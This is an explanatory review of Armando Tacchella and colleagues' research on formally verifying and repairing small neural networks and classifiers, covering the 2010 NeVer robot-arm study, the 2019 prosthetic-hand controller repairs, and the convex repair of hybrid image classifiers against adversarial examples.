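# Armando Tacchella's work on repairing and pruning neural networks for formal verification

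## What repair and pruning mean, and the first repair method of 2010

Armando Tacchella is a computer scientist at the University of Genoa who works on formal verification, which means proving by computation that a system satisfies a stated requirement for every input in a given set, or finding an input that violates it. Since 2010 he and a small group of colleagues have applied it to neural networks and other models that learn their behaviour from data. Much of their work addresses two problems. A trained model may fail verification and need repair, or it may be too large for verification to finish, in which case one can try to shrink it by pruning.

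Tacchella worked on hardware verification before he worked on neural networks. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, he built solvers for propositional logic from 1999 on, and during a visit to Intel in Haifa in 2000 he integrated one of them into the system that Intel used to verify parts of the Pentium IV processor. Three of his main co-authors on neural networks, Luca Pulina, Dario Guidotti and Francesco Leofante, are his former doctoral students. The group's website, Neural Verification, lists Pulina as a full professor and Guidotti as a postdoctoral researcher, both at the University of Sassari. Leofante is an assistant professor at Imperial College London.

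Engineers usually judge a trained network by its average error on examples kept out of training. A proof is useful because a network can score very well on that measure and still fail badly on some rare input. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) criticize relying on accuracy alone for this reason. They also point to adversarial examples, inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, which even the best networks of the time got wrong.

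### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers of simple units called neurons. Numbers enter at the input layer. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies them by its own weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases. The two activation functions relevant here are the logistic function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, r), which most current verifiers are designed for.

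A safety property is a condition that a network's outputs must meet for all inputs in a given set. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) represents it as a pair of sets, one of inputs and one of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the property if every input in the first set leads to an output in the second. The input set usually has infinitely many members, so testing can't prove that the property holds.

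A verifier may return a proof that the property holds, or a counterexample, which is an input on which the network violates the property. It may also fail to decide because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse. A complete verifier always reaches a proof or a real counterexample if it has enough time. Programs that only search for counterexamples are often much faster, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

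Repair means changing a trained model's parameters, directly or by retraining, so that it satisfies a property it failed. Boetius and his co-authors treat this as an optimisation problem, choosing the parameters θ that minimise an objective J(θ), subject to the property holding for every input in the set. The objective might be the training error or the distance from the old parameters. It is needed because a network that outputs zero for every input satisfies many safety properties but is useless. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) has a stricter version, in which the repair may change at most *k* parameters, on the grounds that the rest of the safety argument must still hold afterwards.

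Repair also has a harder logical form than verification, because a verifier looks for one bad input, while a repair method looks for parameters under which no bad input exists. For parameters drawn from a finite grid, the same 2026 analysis places the repair problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, and includes a conjecture that it is as hard as any problem in that class.

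Pruning means removing neurons or connections from a network while trying to keep its accuracy. People mostly do it to fit networks onto small devices, but Guidotti (2021), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, describes using it to make networks easier to verify.

Three kinds of solver do the work behind most of these methods.

- An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can hold. It first treats each constraint as a plain true-or-false symbol and looks for a consistent assignment. It then checks whether the arithmetic agrees, and if not, it adds the reason for the clash to the formula and tries again.
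- A linear program asks for the lowest value of a linear cost under linear constraints. Standard solvers handle even large ones efficiently.
- A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The usual method drops that demand and solves the easier problem, which gives a bound on the true answer. It then picks a variable with a fractional value, say 0.5, and splits the search into one branch where it is 0 and one where it is 1.

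ReLU networks suit SMT and MILP because each neuron outputs either zero or its total input, and both cases are linear. The difficulty in 2010 was that the logistic function has no linear pieces.

### NeVer and its abstraction

Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), gave the first algorithmic method for verifying a neural network and, in the same work, the first repair method driven by a verifier. They noted that engineers, with some exceptions, used neural networks only where safety requirements were lowest, for lack of any effective way to give assurance. Their networks are small. There is one hidden layer of logistic neurons and a single output,

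ν(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ σ(yⱼ) + d, with yⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ,

where the letters *a* and *c* stand for weights and *b* and *d* for biases. The safety property is that ν(x) stays between two thresholds *l* and *h* for every input in a given box. Pulina and Tacchella had in mind such things as the reach of an industrial arm or the dose of a drug.

Arithmetic with functions like σ is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question about it. So their tool, NeVer, checks an abstraction, a simpler model whose possible outputs include all those of the real network. To build it, NeVer replaces the logistic curve with boxes that always contain it. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so over any stretch of width *p* it rises by at most *p*/4. NeVer therefore cuts the horizontal axis into steps of width *p* and gives each step a box of height *p*/4, starting from the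 curve's value at the left end of the step. Far out on either side, where the curve is nearly flat, NeVer uses a single box next to 0 or next to 1.

Each hidden neuron of the abstract network outputs an interval instead of a number, and NeVer combines these intervals using the ordinary rules for adding intervals and multiplying them by constants. At every stage, the interval contains the value the real network would have at that point. The final interval therefore contains the real output, so if every final interval lies between *l* and *h*, every output of the real network does too. This is enough to prove the method sound for any *p*.

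The reverse doesn't hold, because an abstract interval can extend past *h* while the real output stays inside, which produces a spurious counterexample. For a single input, the output interval has width *p*/4 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights cⱼ, so halving *p* halves the possible overshoot. NeVer uses this dependence on *p* in a loop.

1. Build the abstract network for the current *p*.
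2. Ask HySAT, a solver that combines Boolean logic with arithmetic, for a box of inputs on which the abstract output leaves the permitted range. If there is none, the network is safe and the loop ends.
3. If there is one, take the midpoint of the box and run it through the real network. If the real output also leaves the range, the counterexample is real, and the loop ends with the verdict "unsafe".
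4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Divide *p* by a fixed rate and start again.

A similar, well-known loop in hardware verification uses the spurious counterexample to decide where to refine. In NeVer, a spurious counterexample only triggers the refinement, which is the same everywhere on the curve. Pulina and Tacchella give no bound on the number of rounds, and say only that they hope it will be reasonable in practice.

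### The robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella's case study was a PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six rotating joints. The network takes the six joint angles and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis. They used a simulator to produce 141 training examples, all with the tip inside the region they counted as safe, from −0.35 m to 0.35 m. They then trained a network with three hidden neurons, which took 0.64 seconds. They estimated the error by retraining the network 141 times, each time leaving out one example and predicting it. The root mean squared error was 0.024 m and the largest single error was 0.123 m, which they call very satisfactory for this type of application.

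The network should then never predict a position outside ±0.35 m, but it does. NeVer started with *p* = 0.5, divided it by 1.1 at each refinement, and found real counterexamples at ±0.35, ±0.45 and ±0.55 m. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 m, about 64 per cent wider than the intended range. That proof took 11 rounds and about six seconds, with *p* reduced to roughly 0.19 by the last round. NeVer proved the ranges ±0.6 and ±0.65 m in the first round.

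The loop doesn't start with a fine abstraction because the solver would take much longer. Pulina and Tacchella tested this with three neurons on the easy range of ±0.65 m, where the coarsest setting had already proved the property. HySAT took 0.13 seconds with *p* = 0.5, 30 seconds with *p* = 0.05, and 96,116 seconds, or about 27 hours, with *p* = 0.005. Over the same three settings, the solver's internal formula grew from 2,501 clauses to 443,400.

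### Retraining on spurious counterexamples

A proved range of ±0.575 m is too wide to be of much use for this arm, so Pulina and Tacchella next tried to improve the network. Their idea was that a spurious counterexample marks a weak spot. On such an input, the network would break the property if it were slightly less precise, and it may also be unusually inaccurate.

They tested this first by hand. They took the first spurious counterexample from the check at ±0.575 m and used the simulator to find the true position, which was 0.17 m. The network had predicted 0.484 m. This error of 0.31 m was two and a half times the worst one in the leave-one-out test, so the solver had found a large error that the test had missed. They added this input to the training set with its true label and trained again. NeVer proved the new network safe at ±0.4 m. As a control, they trained ten more networks, each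 with one randomly chosen input and its true label added to the original data, and the best ranges ran from ±0.47 to ±0.6 m. A second round, with one more spurious counterexample, gave ±0.355 m, half a centimetre wider than the target on each side. Ten new random controls ended between ±0.4 and ±0.56 m.

This is decent evidence for the weak-spot idea. If the chosen inputs had been no better than random ones, the chance of beating all ten controls would have been one in eleven in each round, and one in 121 in both. But the experiment covered only one arm, one axis and one size of network. The controls also varied widely, and nobody retrained on the original 141 examples alone to see how far the range moves without new information.

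The manual version needs a simulator, and anyone who has an exact simulator can do without the network. So Pulina and Tacchella automated the repair using the network's own output as the label, reasoning that the network should be a fair approximation of the true function. Whenever the loop finds a spurious counterexample, it reduces *p* as before, adds the input and the current network's output for it to the training set, and trains a new network.

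| Range tested | Original network | With automatic retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 m | unsafe (8 rounds, 1.95 s) | unsafe (11 rounds, 9.50 s) |
| ±0.400 m | no result given | unsafe (7 rounds, 6.74 s) |
| ±0.425 m | no result given | unsafe (13 rounds, 24.93 s) |
| ±0.450 m | unsafe (9 rounds, 3.15 s) | safe (3 rounds, 3.11 s) |
| ±0.550 m | unsafe (12 rounds, 6.87 s) | no result given |
| ±0.575 m | safe (11 rounds, 6.16 s) | no result given |

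At ±0.45 m this is a real repair, because the original network had a genuine violation there and, after two added examples, NeVer proved that the new one has none. The proof holds for the final network however it was produced. Refinement also helped. With *p* fixed at 0.5, the loop needed 36 rounds and 59 seconds to reach the same range. By then the added examples amounted to a quarter of the original data, and Pulina and Tacchella warn of overfitting.

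The method failed below ±0.45 m because it takes its new training labels from the network's own output. At a spurious counterexample that output is inside the permitted range, so the label never breaks the property, though it may well be inaccurate. At the weak spot described above, for example, the automatic version would have added 0.484 m where the manual one added 0.17 m. At a real counterexample the output itself violates the property, and training on it would only reinforce the fault. The loop therefore cannot use the violations that repair is meant to remove, and it stops when it finds one. This happened at ±0.425, ±0.4 and ±0.35 m, so the method never reached the range the designers had wanted.

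The evidence for the automatic version is also weaker than for the manual one. Its test had no random controls, and the best random control in the first manual round had reached ±0.47 m with a single extra example, although that example had a true label. Pulina and Tacchella report no prediction error for any of the repaired networks, so any loss of accuracy that came with the tighter range is unknown.

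They acknowledged that they had no precise explanation of why spurious counterexamples help. They also found cases in which adding one example and retraining left NeVer unable to confirm a range it had proved before. Retraining changes all the weights at once, so a proof about the old network may not hold for the new one. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. They warn that retraining changes a controller's behaviour everywhere and may introduce new failures, so they patch only selected regions. Other later methods use SMT or MILP to change the weights directly.

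In 2023, Boetius and colleagues studied a tidier repair procedure than NeVer's. It alternates between finding a real counterexample and choosing new parameters that remove all those found so far. They proved that it terminates for linear models and single neurons, provided that the verifier always returns the worst violation. They left the question open for whole networks with bounded inputs, the case that matters in practice. If the verifier can return any counterexample, the procedure can run forever even on a trivial model. Take the model θ − x, where x is between 0 and 1 and the output must not be negative, so the repair has to reach θ = 1. The verifier may return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2, and a repair that raises θ just enough each time never gets past 1/2. In their experiments, however, arbitrary counterexamples worked well, and on the larger networks they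 usually gave faster repair than worst violations did. These results do not transfer directly to NeVer, which trains on spurious counterexamples and has no step that forces the new network to respect them.

The case study drew criticism too. The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* points out that anyone who needs an output between −0.35 and 0.35 can clamp it after the network has run, and that the position of an arm's tip can be calculated from its joint angles with plain geometry. Clamping would have fully satisfied the property without retraining, which the repair did not, so the arm example tests the method but gives no reason to use it. The post also expresses doubt that repeated retraining would be practical for a network that takes days to train.

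Tacchella and his co-authors came to a similar view. *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020), which presents a successor tool, describes the original as able to "(try to) repair" a network. Two years earlier, Leofante and colleagues had identified size as the main limitation of the 2010 method. It dealt with networks of some tens of neurons, and its encoding hardly scales to the deep networks that people use in applications.

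## Repairing prosthetic hand controllers, 2019

The group next worked on repairing another small model, a controller for a prosthetic hand, but this time no textbook formula could replace the model. Sensors on the forearm pick up the electrical activity of the muscles, and the controller infers from these signals what the wearer wants the hand to do. In 2019, Guidotti, Leofante and Tacchella, working with Claudio Castellini of the German Aerospace Center, published two repair methods, one built on an SMT solver and the other on a linear program.

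### The fault

*Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2019) describes how each wearer trains the controller in a short session. The wearer rests, makes a fist, bends the wrist and so on, while the software records a cluster of sensor readings for each action. It pairs each cluster with fixed targets, 0 for a motor that should stay still and 1 for a motor that should be fully active. The data therefore contain only rest and one level of effort per action, and the learning method has to estimate the motor targets for all other readings.

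The prediction can be badly wrong at high effort. People tend to grip harder to steady an object, often harder than they did in training. In the example that Guidotti and colleagues plot, the predicted grasp weakens once the effort passes the training level and reaches zero at about twice that level, so a wearer who squeezed that hard would drop the object. Recording more data at high effort is a poor remedy because the repeated strong contractions cause strain and fatigue.

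The model is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on random cosine features:

f(x) = w·Φ(x), with Φ(x) = √2 cos(Ωx + β).

Here *x* holds the sensor readings. The software draws the matrix Ω and the phases β at random once, then uses them to turn *x* into *D* cosine values, called features. Training sets only the weights *w*. The output is therefore linear in the weights but not in the readings. One could draw the model as a shallow network with a single hidden layer of cosine neurons whose incoming weights are fixed.

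This design also explains the fault. With many features, the model approximates a Gaussian kernel method, which predicts by similarity to the training examples. Similarity decreases with distance, so the prediction tends to approach zero for inputs far from all the recorded clusters.

To state a safety property, one needs a definition of "gripping harder". Guidotti and colleagues assume that as a person performs an action with more force, the readings move along the straight line that starts at the average reading for rest and passes through the average reading for the action:

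x(t) = x_rest + t (x_action − x_rest).

The wearer is at rest at *t* = 0 and exerts the effort shown in training at *t* = 1. The property is that f(x(t)) ≥ 1 for every *t* ≥ 1.

The property only makes sense with an upper limit on *t*, which the operating range of the sensors supplies. Along the line, the output is a finite sum of cosine waves, whose average over a long enough stretch is close to zero, so no choice of weights could keep it above 1 forever. The line is also an approximation. Guidotti and colleagues cite physiological studies in support of it, but they warn that extreme flexion or tired muscles would push the readings off it. They expect readings near the line to behave similarly because cosines are smooth, which is plausible, but the property only covers readings on the line.

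### Repair with a solver

Cosines make the verification question undecidable in general, as the logistic function did in the 2010 work. The group used dReal instead of an abstraction. This SMT solver handles cosines directly but allows a small numerical tolerance, δ.

1. Train the controller on the recorded data.
2. For each action, ask dReal whether the output falls below 1 at some *t* ≥ 1.
3. If it does, generate synthetic readings scattered around that unsafe point, with the same spread as the recorded cluster for the action. Label them 0 for the motors that the action does not use. For the others, use the height of a straight line that rises from 0 at rest through 1 at the training effort, plus an offset set by experiment.
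4. Retrain with the synthetic data included, and repeat until dReal finds no unsafe point for any action.

Unlike the 2010 loop, which took its labels from the faulty network, the 2019 loop can learn from a real violation because its labels come from prior knowledge of how the hand should respond. In a typical run, the output beyond *t* = 1 gets closer to a rising straight line with each round.

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines the meaning of δ. A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" is exact, so if dReal returns it here, no unsafe point exists in the range. "δ-satisfiable" means only that a solution exists once every constraint is relaxed by δ, which here means that the output can fall below 1 + δ. An output slightly above 1 can therefore cause a false alarm, which leads to an unneeded round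 of retraining but not to the acceptance of an unsafe controller. Guidotti and colleagues describe their guarantee as holding "within the approximation defined by δ", but it is stronger than that, because the loop stops only when dReal returns "unsatisfiable".

### The tests with people

Guidotti and colleagues compared an unrepaired controller with one repaired using the dReal solver and one repaired by a simpler loop that replaces dReal with a grid search. The grid search evaluates the output at points 0.001 apart along each line. It could miss a violation between two points, and they state that finding no violations this way provides no formal guarantee.

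Eighteen able-bodied volunteers each wore a bracelet with eight sensors and used it to steer a virtual hand. A second virtual hand showed the posture to copy. Volunteers had 15 seconds per task to match the posture to within 15 per cent and hold it for 1.5 seconds. Each person did 36 tasks, with the controllers and tasks in random order.

In the first test, six people used the controllers as they were. Success rates did not differ significantly, though the solver-repaired controller averaged 79 per cent and some people completed every task with it. But both repairs significantly increased the share of time during which the output was high enough, as one would expect, because a repaired controller treats a wider range of effort as full activation.

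The second test, with the other twelve people, targeted the fault directly. The experimenters multiplied every output by 0.75, so the hand on the screen moved only three-quarters of the way to its target when volunteers used the same effort as in training. The volunteers responded by pushing harder, into the region where the prediction falls.

| | Unrepaired | Repaired with dReal | Repaired with grid search |
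|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, second test | 14.58% | 46.53% | 45.83% |
| Time at the required activation, second test | 12.76% | 46.79% | 42.59% |
| Average repair time, first test | – | 15.3 s | 10.7 s |
| Average repair time, second test | – | 16.7 s | 14.1 s |

Both repaired controllers performed statistically significantly better than the unrepaired one, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Repair took place once, before use, and added no time to each prediction.

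The second test is good evidence that the repairs help where the fault occurs. It doesn't show how often wearers would encounter the fault on their own, because the experimenters led them to it. The first test gives little evidence that they encountered it often in ordinary screen tasks.

It is also doubtful that the proved property caused the improvement. The property requires an output of at least 1, and the second test displayed an output of 1 as 0.75. If the 15 per cent tolerance applies on that scale, a volunteer needed at least 0.85 on the screen, or an output of about 1.13. The rising labels on the synthetic data supply that extra output. Both repairs use these labels, which would explain why volunteers did about as well with the grid search as with the solver.

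Guidotti and colleagues still recommend the solver because only it gives a guarantee. But they expect it to need dramatically more computation on harder problems, while the grid search should remain practical. They do not claim that either method is ready for daily use. No amputee took part, nobody wore a physical hand, and the volunteers sat with an elbow on an armrest. The tests therefore left out movement, added weights, fatigue and shifting electrodes, all of which usually matter in daily life.

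### LP-Repair

Retraining on synthetic data encourages the output to rise at an unsafe point but doesn't force it to. The group's second method, which Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2019), in *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization*, call LP-Repair, does force it. It uses no synthetic data and changes the weights directly. Write εᵢ for the change in weight wᵢ. For one action, LP-Repair looks for the changes that minimise

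Σᵢ |εᵢ| + Σₗ |yₗ − (w + ε)·Φ(xₗ)| + s

under three kinds of constraint:

- (w + ε)·Φ(x_rest) = 0, so the motor stays still at rest;
- 1 − s ≤ (w + ε)·Φ(x_action) ≤ 1 + s, so the output is about 1 at the training effort;
- (w + ε)·Φ(x_unsafe) ≥ 1 for every unsafe point found so far.

The first sum keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The second is the error on a sample of the training examples, where yₗ is the target for example xₗ. The slack *s* allows a small deviation at the centre of the action's cluster. A standard trick removes the absolute values, which are not linear, by replacing |ε| with a new variable *u*, requiring *u* ≥ ε and *u* ≥ −ε, and minimising *u*.

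The cosines don't complicate the optimisation because every point in the program is already known. The software computes Φ for each point beforehand, so the solver only handles fixed numbers multiplied by unknown weights. Guidotti and colleagues call this formulating the repair in feature space. The group later used convex optimisation on image classifiers too.

The trick doesn't help in the search for unsafe points, because the unknown there is *t*, which is inside the cosines. Instead, LP-Repair evaluates the controller at evenly spaced points along each line and picks the one where the output falls furthest short. It adds a constraint for that point, solves the program again, and repeats until no sampled point is unsafe.

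Guidotti and colleagues tested LP-Repair on 18 datasets of 320 readings each, recorded from people at the German Aerospace Center. They varied the number of features and the share of the training data in the second sum, which included every 10th, 50th or 100th example (32, 6 or 3 in total). The table shows some of their results for the power grasp. The errors are mean squared errors on the training data, averaged over the datasets.

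| Examples in the cost | Features (*D*) | Error before | Error after | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 0.0140 | 0.4370 | 7.0 s |
| 32 | 100 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 39.8 s |
| 32 | 300 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 179.0 s |
| 6 | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0151 | 26.9 s |
| 6 | 300 | 0.0005 | 0.0157 | 110.4 s |
| 3 | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0517 | 25.4 s |
| 3 | 150 | 0.0009 | 0.0349 | 36.2 s |
| 3 | 200, 250 or 300 | – | no successful repair | – |

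With 32 examples and at least 50 features, repair roughly doubled or tripled the error, which stayed very small. With only six examples, the error grew by a factor of 13 to 31. Ten features were too few at every setting. The repaired controller had an error of 0.44. A controller that always output zero would have an error of 0.25 if the four recorded actions had equal shares of the data, so the repaired controller may be useless even if it meets its constraints.

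The failures in the last row affected all 18 datasets. The linear-programming solver reported conditioning problems, in which small rounding errors grow large enough to spoil the answer. These failures contradict the paper's statements that the procedure terminated successfully in all tests and that repair was feasible at every sampling rate for controllers with an initial error below 0.1 per cent. The controllers that failed were in that group. Guidotti and colleagues do not give the repaired controllers' error on new data or report any tests in which people used them.

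LP-Repair keeps the features fixed, so it is equivalent to repairing only the last layer of a network. In later work on leg prostheses, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) reports a test in which changing the last layer alone gave no feasible repair, and *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) objects more generally that this restriction drastically reduces the space of possible repairs.

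### Sampled and solver-checked safety

LP-Repair stops when a set of sampled points looks safe, but the property covers every *t* in the range. Guidotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it continues until the controller is "mathematically guaranteed to be safe". The linear program guarantees the required output only at the points on its list, apart from rounding. The same four people wrote that the grid search, which works in much the same way, gave no formal guarantee.

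Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, had already distinguished exact from approximate checks in loops that alternate between optimising against known bad cases and searching for the worst new one. Their setting includes LP-Repair's, since the constraints are simple in the chosen quantities (the weights) and may depend in any way on the uncertain one (*t*). A finite list of cases can be checked exactly, but a grid over a continuous range gives only an approximate check, which they note cannot guarantee that a solution meets the constraints.

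For these controllers the gap would be cheap to close. Gao and colleagues prove their main theorem by combining a finite grid with a bound on how much a function can change between neighbouring points, and here such a bound is easy to write down. Along the line, feature *i* is a cosine in *t* with frequency aᵢ = Ωᵢ·(x_action − x_rest), where Ωᵢ is row *i* of Ω. The slope of the output is therefore never steeper than

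L = √2 Σᵢ |wᵢ| |aᵢ|.

If the grid points are a distance *h* apart, every *t* lies within *h*/2 of one of them. So if the output is at least 1 + *Lh*/2 at every grid point, it is at least 1 everywhere in between. With *h* = 0.001 and *L* = 20, for example, a margin of 0.01 would be enough for a proof. Neither of the 2019 papers includes such a bound. By the same reasoning, a violation between such closely spaced points can't be large, and a wearer would hardly notice it.

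Dense sampling is possible only because each property concerns a single line. A grid with the same spacing over a unit cube in all eight sensor readings would need about 10²⁴ points. Sparse sampling gives much weaker evidence, as an experiment by Kresse and colleagues illustrates. Their controller for a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but a verifier that tracks whole sets of states could not certify it until they had changed its action in 39 small regions. They leave open whether the samples had missed rare failures or the verifier was too coarse.

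### Whether the loops must stop

A loop that keeps finding and fixing unsafe points might never finish. Boetius and colleagues have termination results that cover linear models and single neurons but not whole networks with bounded inputs. They cite the muscle-control study as an example of repairing support vector machines and linear regression models, but their proof for linear regression does not apply to it. That proof requires the output to be linear in the input, so that the worst violation always lies at one of the input set's finitely many corners. The hand controller is linear in its weights but not in *t*, so its worst point can lie anywhere in the range.

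The proof for single neurons doesn't apply either, because it requires an output that moves in only one direction as an input grows, but here the fault is that the output rises and then falls. The counterexample for unbounded inputs doesn't apply because the sensors limit *t*. So none of the proofs settles whether LP-Repair must stop for the property as stated.

As implemented, LP-Repair has to stop because it checks only a finite set of points. Each round adds at least one of these points to the constraints, and every later solution respects those constraints, so the same point can't be unsafe again. The number of rounds therefore cannot exceed the number of sampled points, provided that the linear program has a solution and the solver finds it. The conditioning failures show that the solver can fail to find one in practice. Boetius and colleagues mention older termination results for program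 synthesis that hold only for finite input domains, and the sampled version of LP-Repair has such a domain.

Mutapcic and Boyd show that a loop of this form converges to the best solution if the check is exact over the whole range. The loop might still never stop, since the violation could keep shrinking without reaching zero. A safety margin would guarantee that it stops. Suppose each constraint requires 1 + *m* at an unsafe point instead of 1. A controller whose slope is at most L then stays above 1 within a distance *m*/L of that point, so the next unsafe point must be farther away, and only finitely many such points fit on a bounded line. This argument needs a single L that holds in every round. The penalty on weight changes provides one, as long as some controller meets the stricter requirement everywhere.

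No comparable argument exists for the dReal loop, because the solver may return any unsafe point, not necessarily the worst, and retraining may not remove it. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) describes a procedure that always ends. It treats repair as a single problem of finding weights that work for every *t*. It starts from a box of possible weights and uses each counterexample to cut parts of the box away, whereas an ordinary loop proposes weights and tests them. It ends either with a proof that no weights in the box work or with weights that satisfy the property up to δ. Here the tolerance weakens safety, because the output may be as low as 1 − δ, so the required minimum would have to be set to 1 + δ at the start. The box would also have one dimension per weight, and with a hundred or more weights the search would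 probably be too slow.

Kresse and colleagues' termination proof, published in November 2026, also relies on finiteness. Their controllers divide the possible states into finitely many cells and apply one action in each, so there are only finitely many repairs to consider. Their verifier checks whole cells instead of sampled points, so a certificate covers every state the system can reach. The procedure ends with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". They certified all five of their cruise controllers this way. A fine-tuning method that was also given only the states that count as a collision produced no controller that was safe in every simulated run. Citing 2023 results by Boetius and colleagues, they write that repair by fine-tuning is not guaranteed to terminate.

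## Repairing convolutional image classifiers, 2019

LP-Repair suits the hand controller because all of that model's trained weights are in its last, linear step. An image classifier has trained weights in many layers, and its output is not linear in most of those weights. Later in 2019, the group therefore froze a classifier's early layers, replaced the later ones with a linear model, and repaired only that model.

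Guidotti and Leofante (2019) reported preliminary experiments in a workshop paper, *Repair of Convolutional Neural Networks using Convex Optimization*. Guidotti, Leofante, Pulina and Tacchella (2019) published a progress report, *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, in a conference volume edited by Alviano, Greco and Scarcello (2019). The two papers share their equations and nearly all their numbers. The progress report adds the training settings, a link to the code and a clearer acknowledgment that the repaired models remain vulnerable.

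### Hybrid networks

A convolutional network is a feed-forward network built for images. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, such as 5 by 5 pixels, and all neurons that detect the same pattern share one set of weights, called a kernel. Pooling layers then shrink the result, here by keeping the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. After several such layers, the image has become a list of numbers, called its features. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every output of the previous layer, then classify the image based on these features.

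The group trained one network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a larger one on CIFAR10, which contains small colour images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then kept the convolutional and pooling layers and replaced the fully connected ones with a linear support vector machine (SVM). This computes one linear score per class,

fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ,

where *x* is the list of features, and picks the class with the highest score. Training places a flat boundary between each class and the other nine, as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The group called the result a hybrid network. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers reuse the trained early layers of one network for a new task.

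| | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original network | 97.12% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy with a linear SVM | 98.72% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy with a kernel SVM (workshop paper only) | 98.86% | 85.51% |
| Features | 800 | 4,096 |
| Weights open to repair | about 8,000 | 40,960 |

The replacement did not reduce accuracy on either dataset. The accuracy gain on MNIST may only mean that the original network needed more training, since it had just ten passes through the data, according to the progress report. The kernel SVM, whose boundaries can curve, did about as well as the linear one, but Guidotti and Leofante left it out of the repair because it would have made the optimisation nonlinear.

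For MNIST, the swap reduced the number of weights to repair from 405,510 to about 8,000. Both papers report that the fully connected layers hold 99.5 per cent of each original network's parameters, which is too high. In the CIFAR10 network, the last convolutional layer has 256 kernels of 3 by 3 that each read 256 channels, giving about 590,000 weights. This is an eighth of the total the papers give for the whole network. The frozen part is therefore larger than the papers' percentage implies, and repair cannot correct any faults in it.

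### The repair problem

The group generated adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method. This method computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error.

Let xⱼ be the features of one adversarial image, wᵢⱼ the SVM's weight for class *i* and feature *j*, and yᵢ the score that class *i* should get. The repair looks for weight changes γᵢⱼ and slacks δᵢ ≥ 0 that minimise

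Σᵢ Σⱼ |γᵢⱼ| + Σᵢ δᵢ

under the constraint, for every class *i*, that

yᵢ − δᵢ ≤ Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ) xⱼ ≤ yᵢ + δᵢ.

The penalty on weight changes and the slack work as in LP-Repair. The group called the yᵢ the correct scores without explaining how it obtained them. The scores of the unaltered image would be an obvious choice. This problem lacks LP-Repair's term for the error on training examples and its strict requirement at every unsafe point, so only the weight penalty protects the accuracy on ordinary images.

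In a small example, one class has weights (1, −1), the image has features (1, 2), and the target score is 1. The current score is 1 − 2 = −1, which is 2 too low. Raising the first weight by 2 would close the gap, as would a slack of 2, and either would add 2 to the objective being minimized. Raising the second weight by 1 also closes the gap but adds only 1, because that weight multiplies a feature of 2. The optimal repair therefore changes the weights to (1, 0).

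Now shrink the features to (0.25, 0.5). The score is −0.25 and the gap is 1.25. Closing it through the second weight costs 1.25/0.5 = 2.5, but slack costs 1.25, so the cheapest "repair" leaves the weights alone. This happens whenever every feature is below 1 in size. If *M* is the size of the largest feature and *r* is the gap, weight changes that add up to *G* can move the score by at most *MG*. The total cost is then at least

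G + |r| − MG = |r| + (1 − M)G,

which is lowest at *G* = 0 when *M* is below 1. Multiplying the slack term by any constant greater than 1/*M* would fix this. The repaired MNIST model did behave differently from the unrepaired one, so either some features exceeded 1 or the code weighted the terms differently from the printed formula.

If the largest feature exceeds 1, the optimal repair for a single image changes only that feature's weight for each class and uses no slack. Changing these ten weights is enough to give the image exactly the intended scores.

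For CIFAR10, the solver could not handle 40,960 weight variables, so the group selected features first. They compared each feature's values on original and adversarial images using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired measurements differ systematically. They kept features with a p-value below 0.1, which left fewer than 600 features and fewer than 6,000 variables. This threshold is loose enough that about 410 of the 4,096 features would be expected to pass by chance even if the attack had affected none of them, so many of the selected features may be noise.

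The selection was also avoidable, because no constraint or term in the objective links the weights of different classes. The problem therefore splits into ten separate ones with 4,096 weight variables each, fewer than the solver handled after selection.

### Results

Before any repair, the hybrids were more vulnerable to the attack than the original networks. Guidotti and Leofante said this agreed with an existing hypothesis that adversarial examples arise because models behave too linearly. They did not see this vulnerability as a limitation, since they planned to repair the hybrids anyway.

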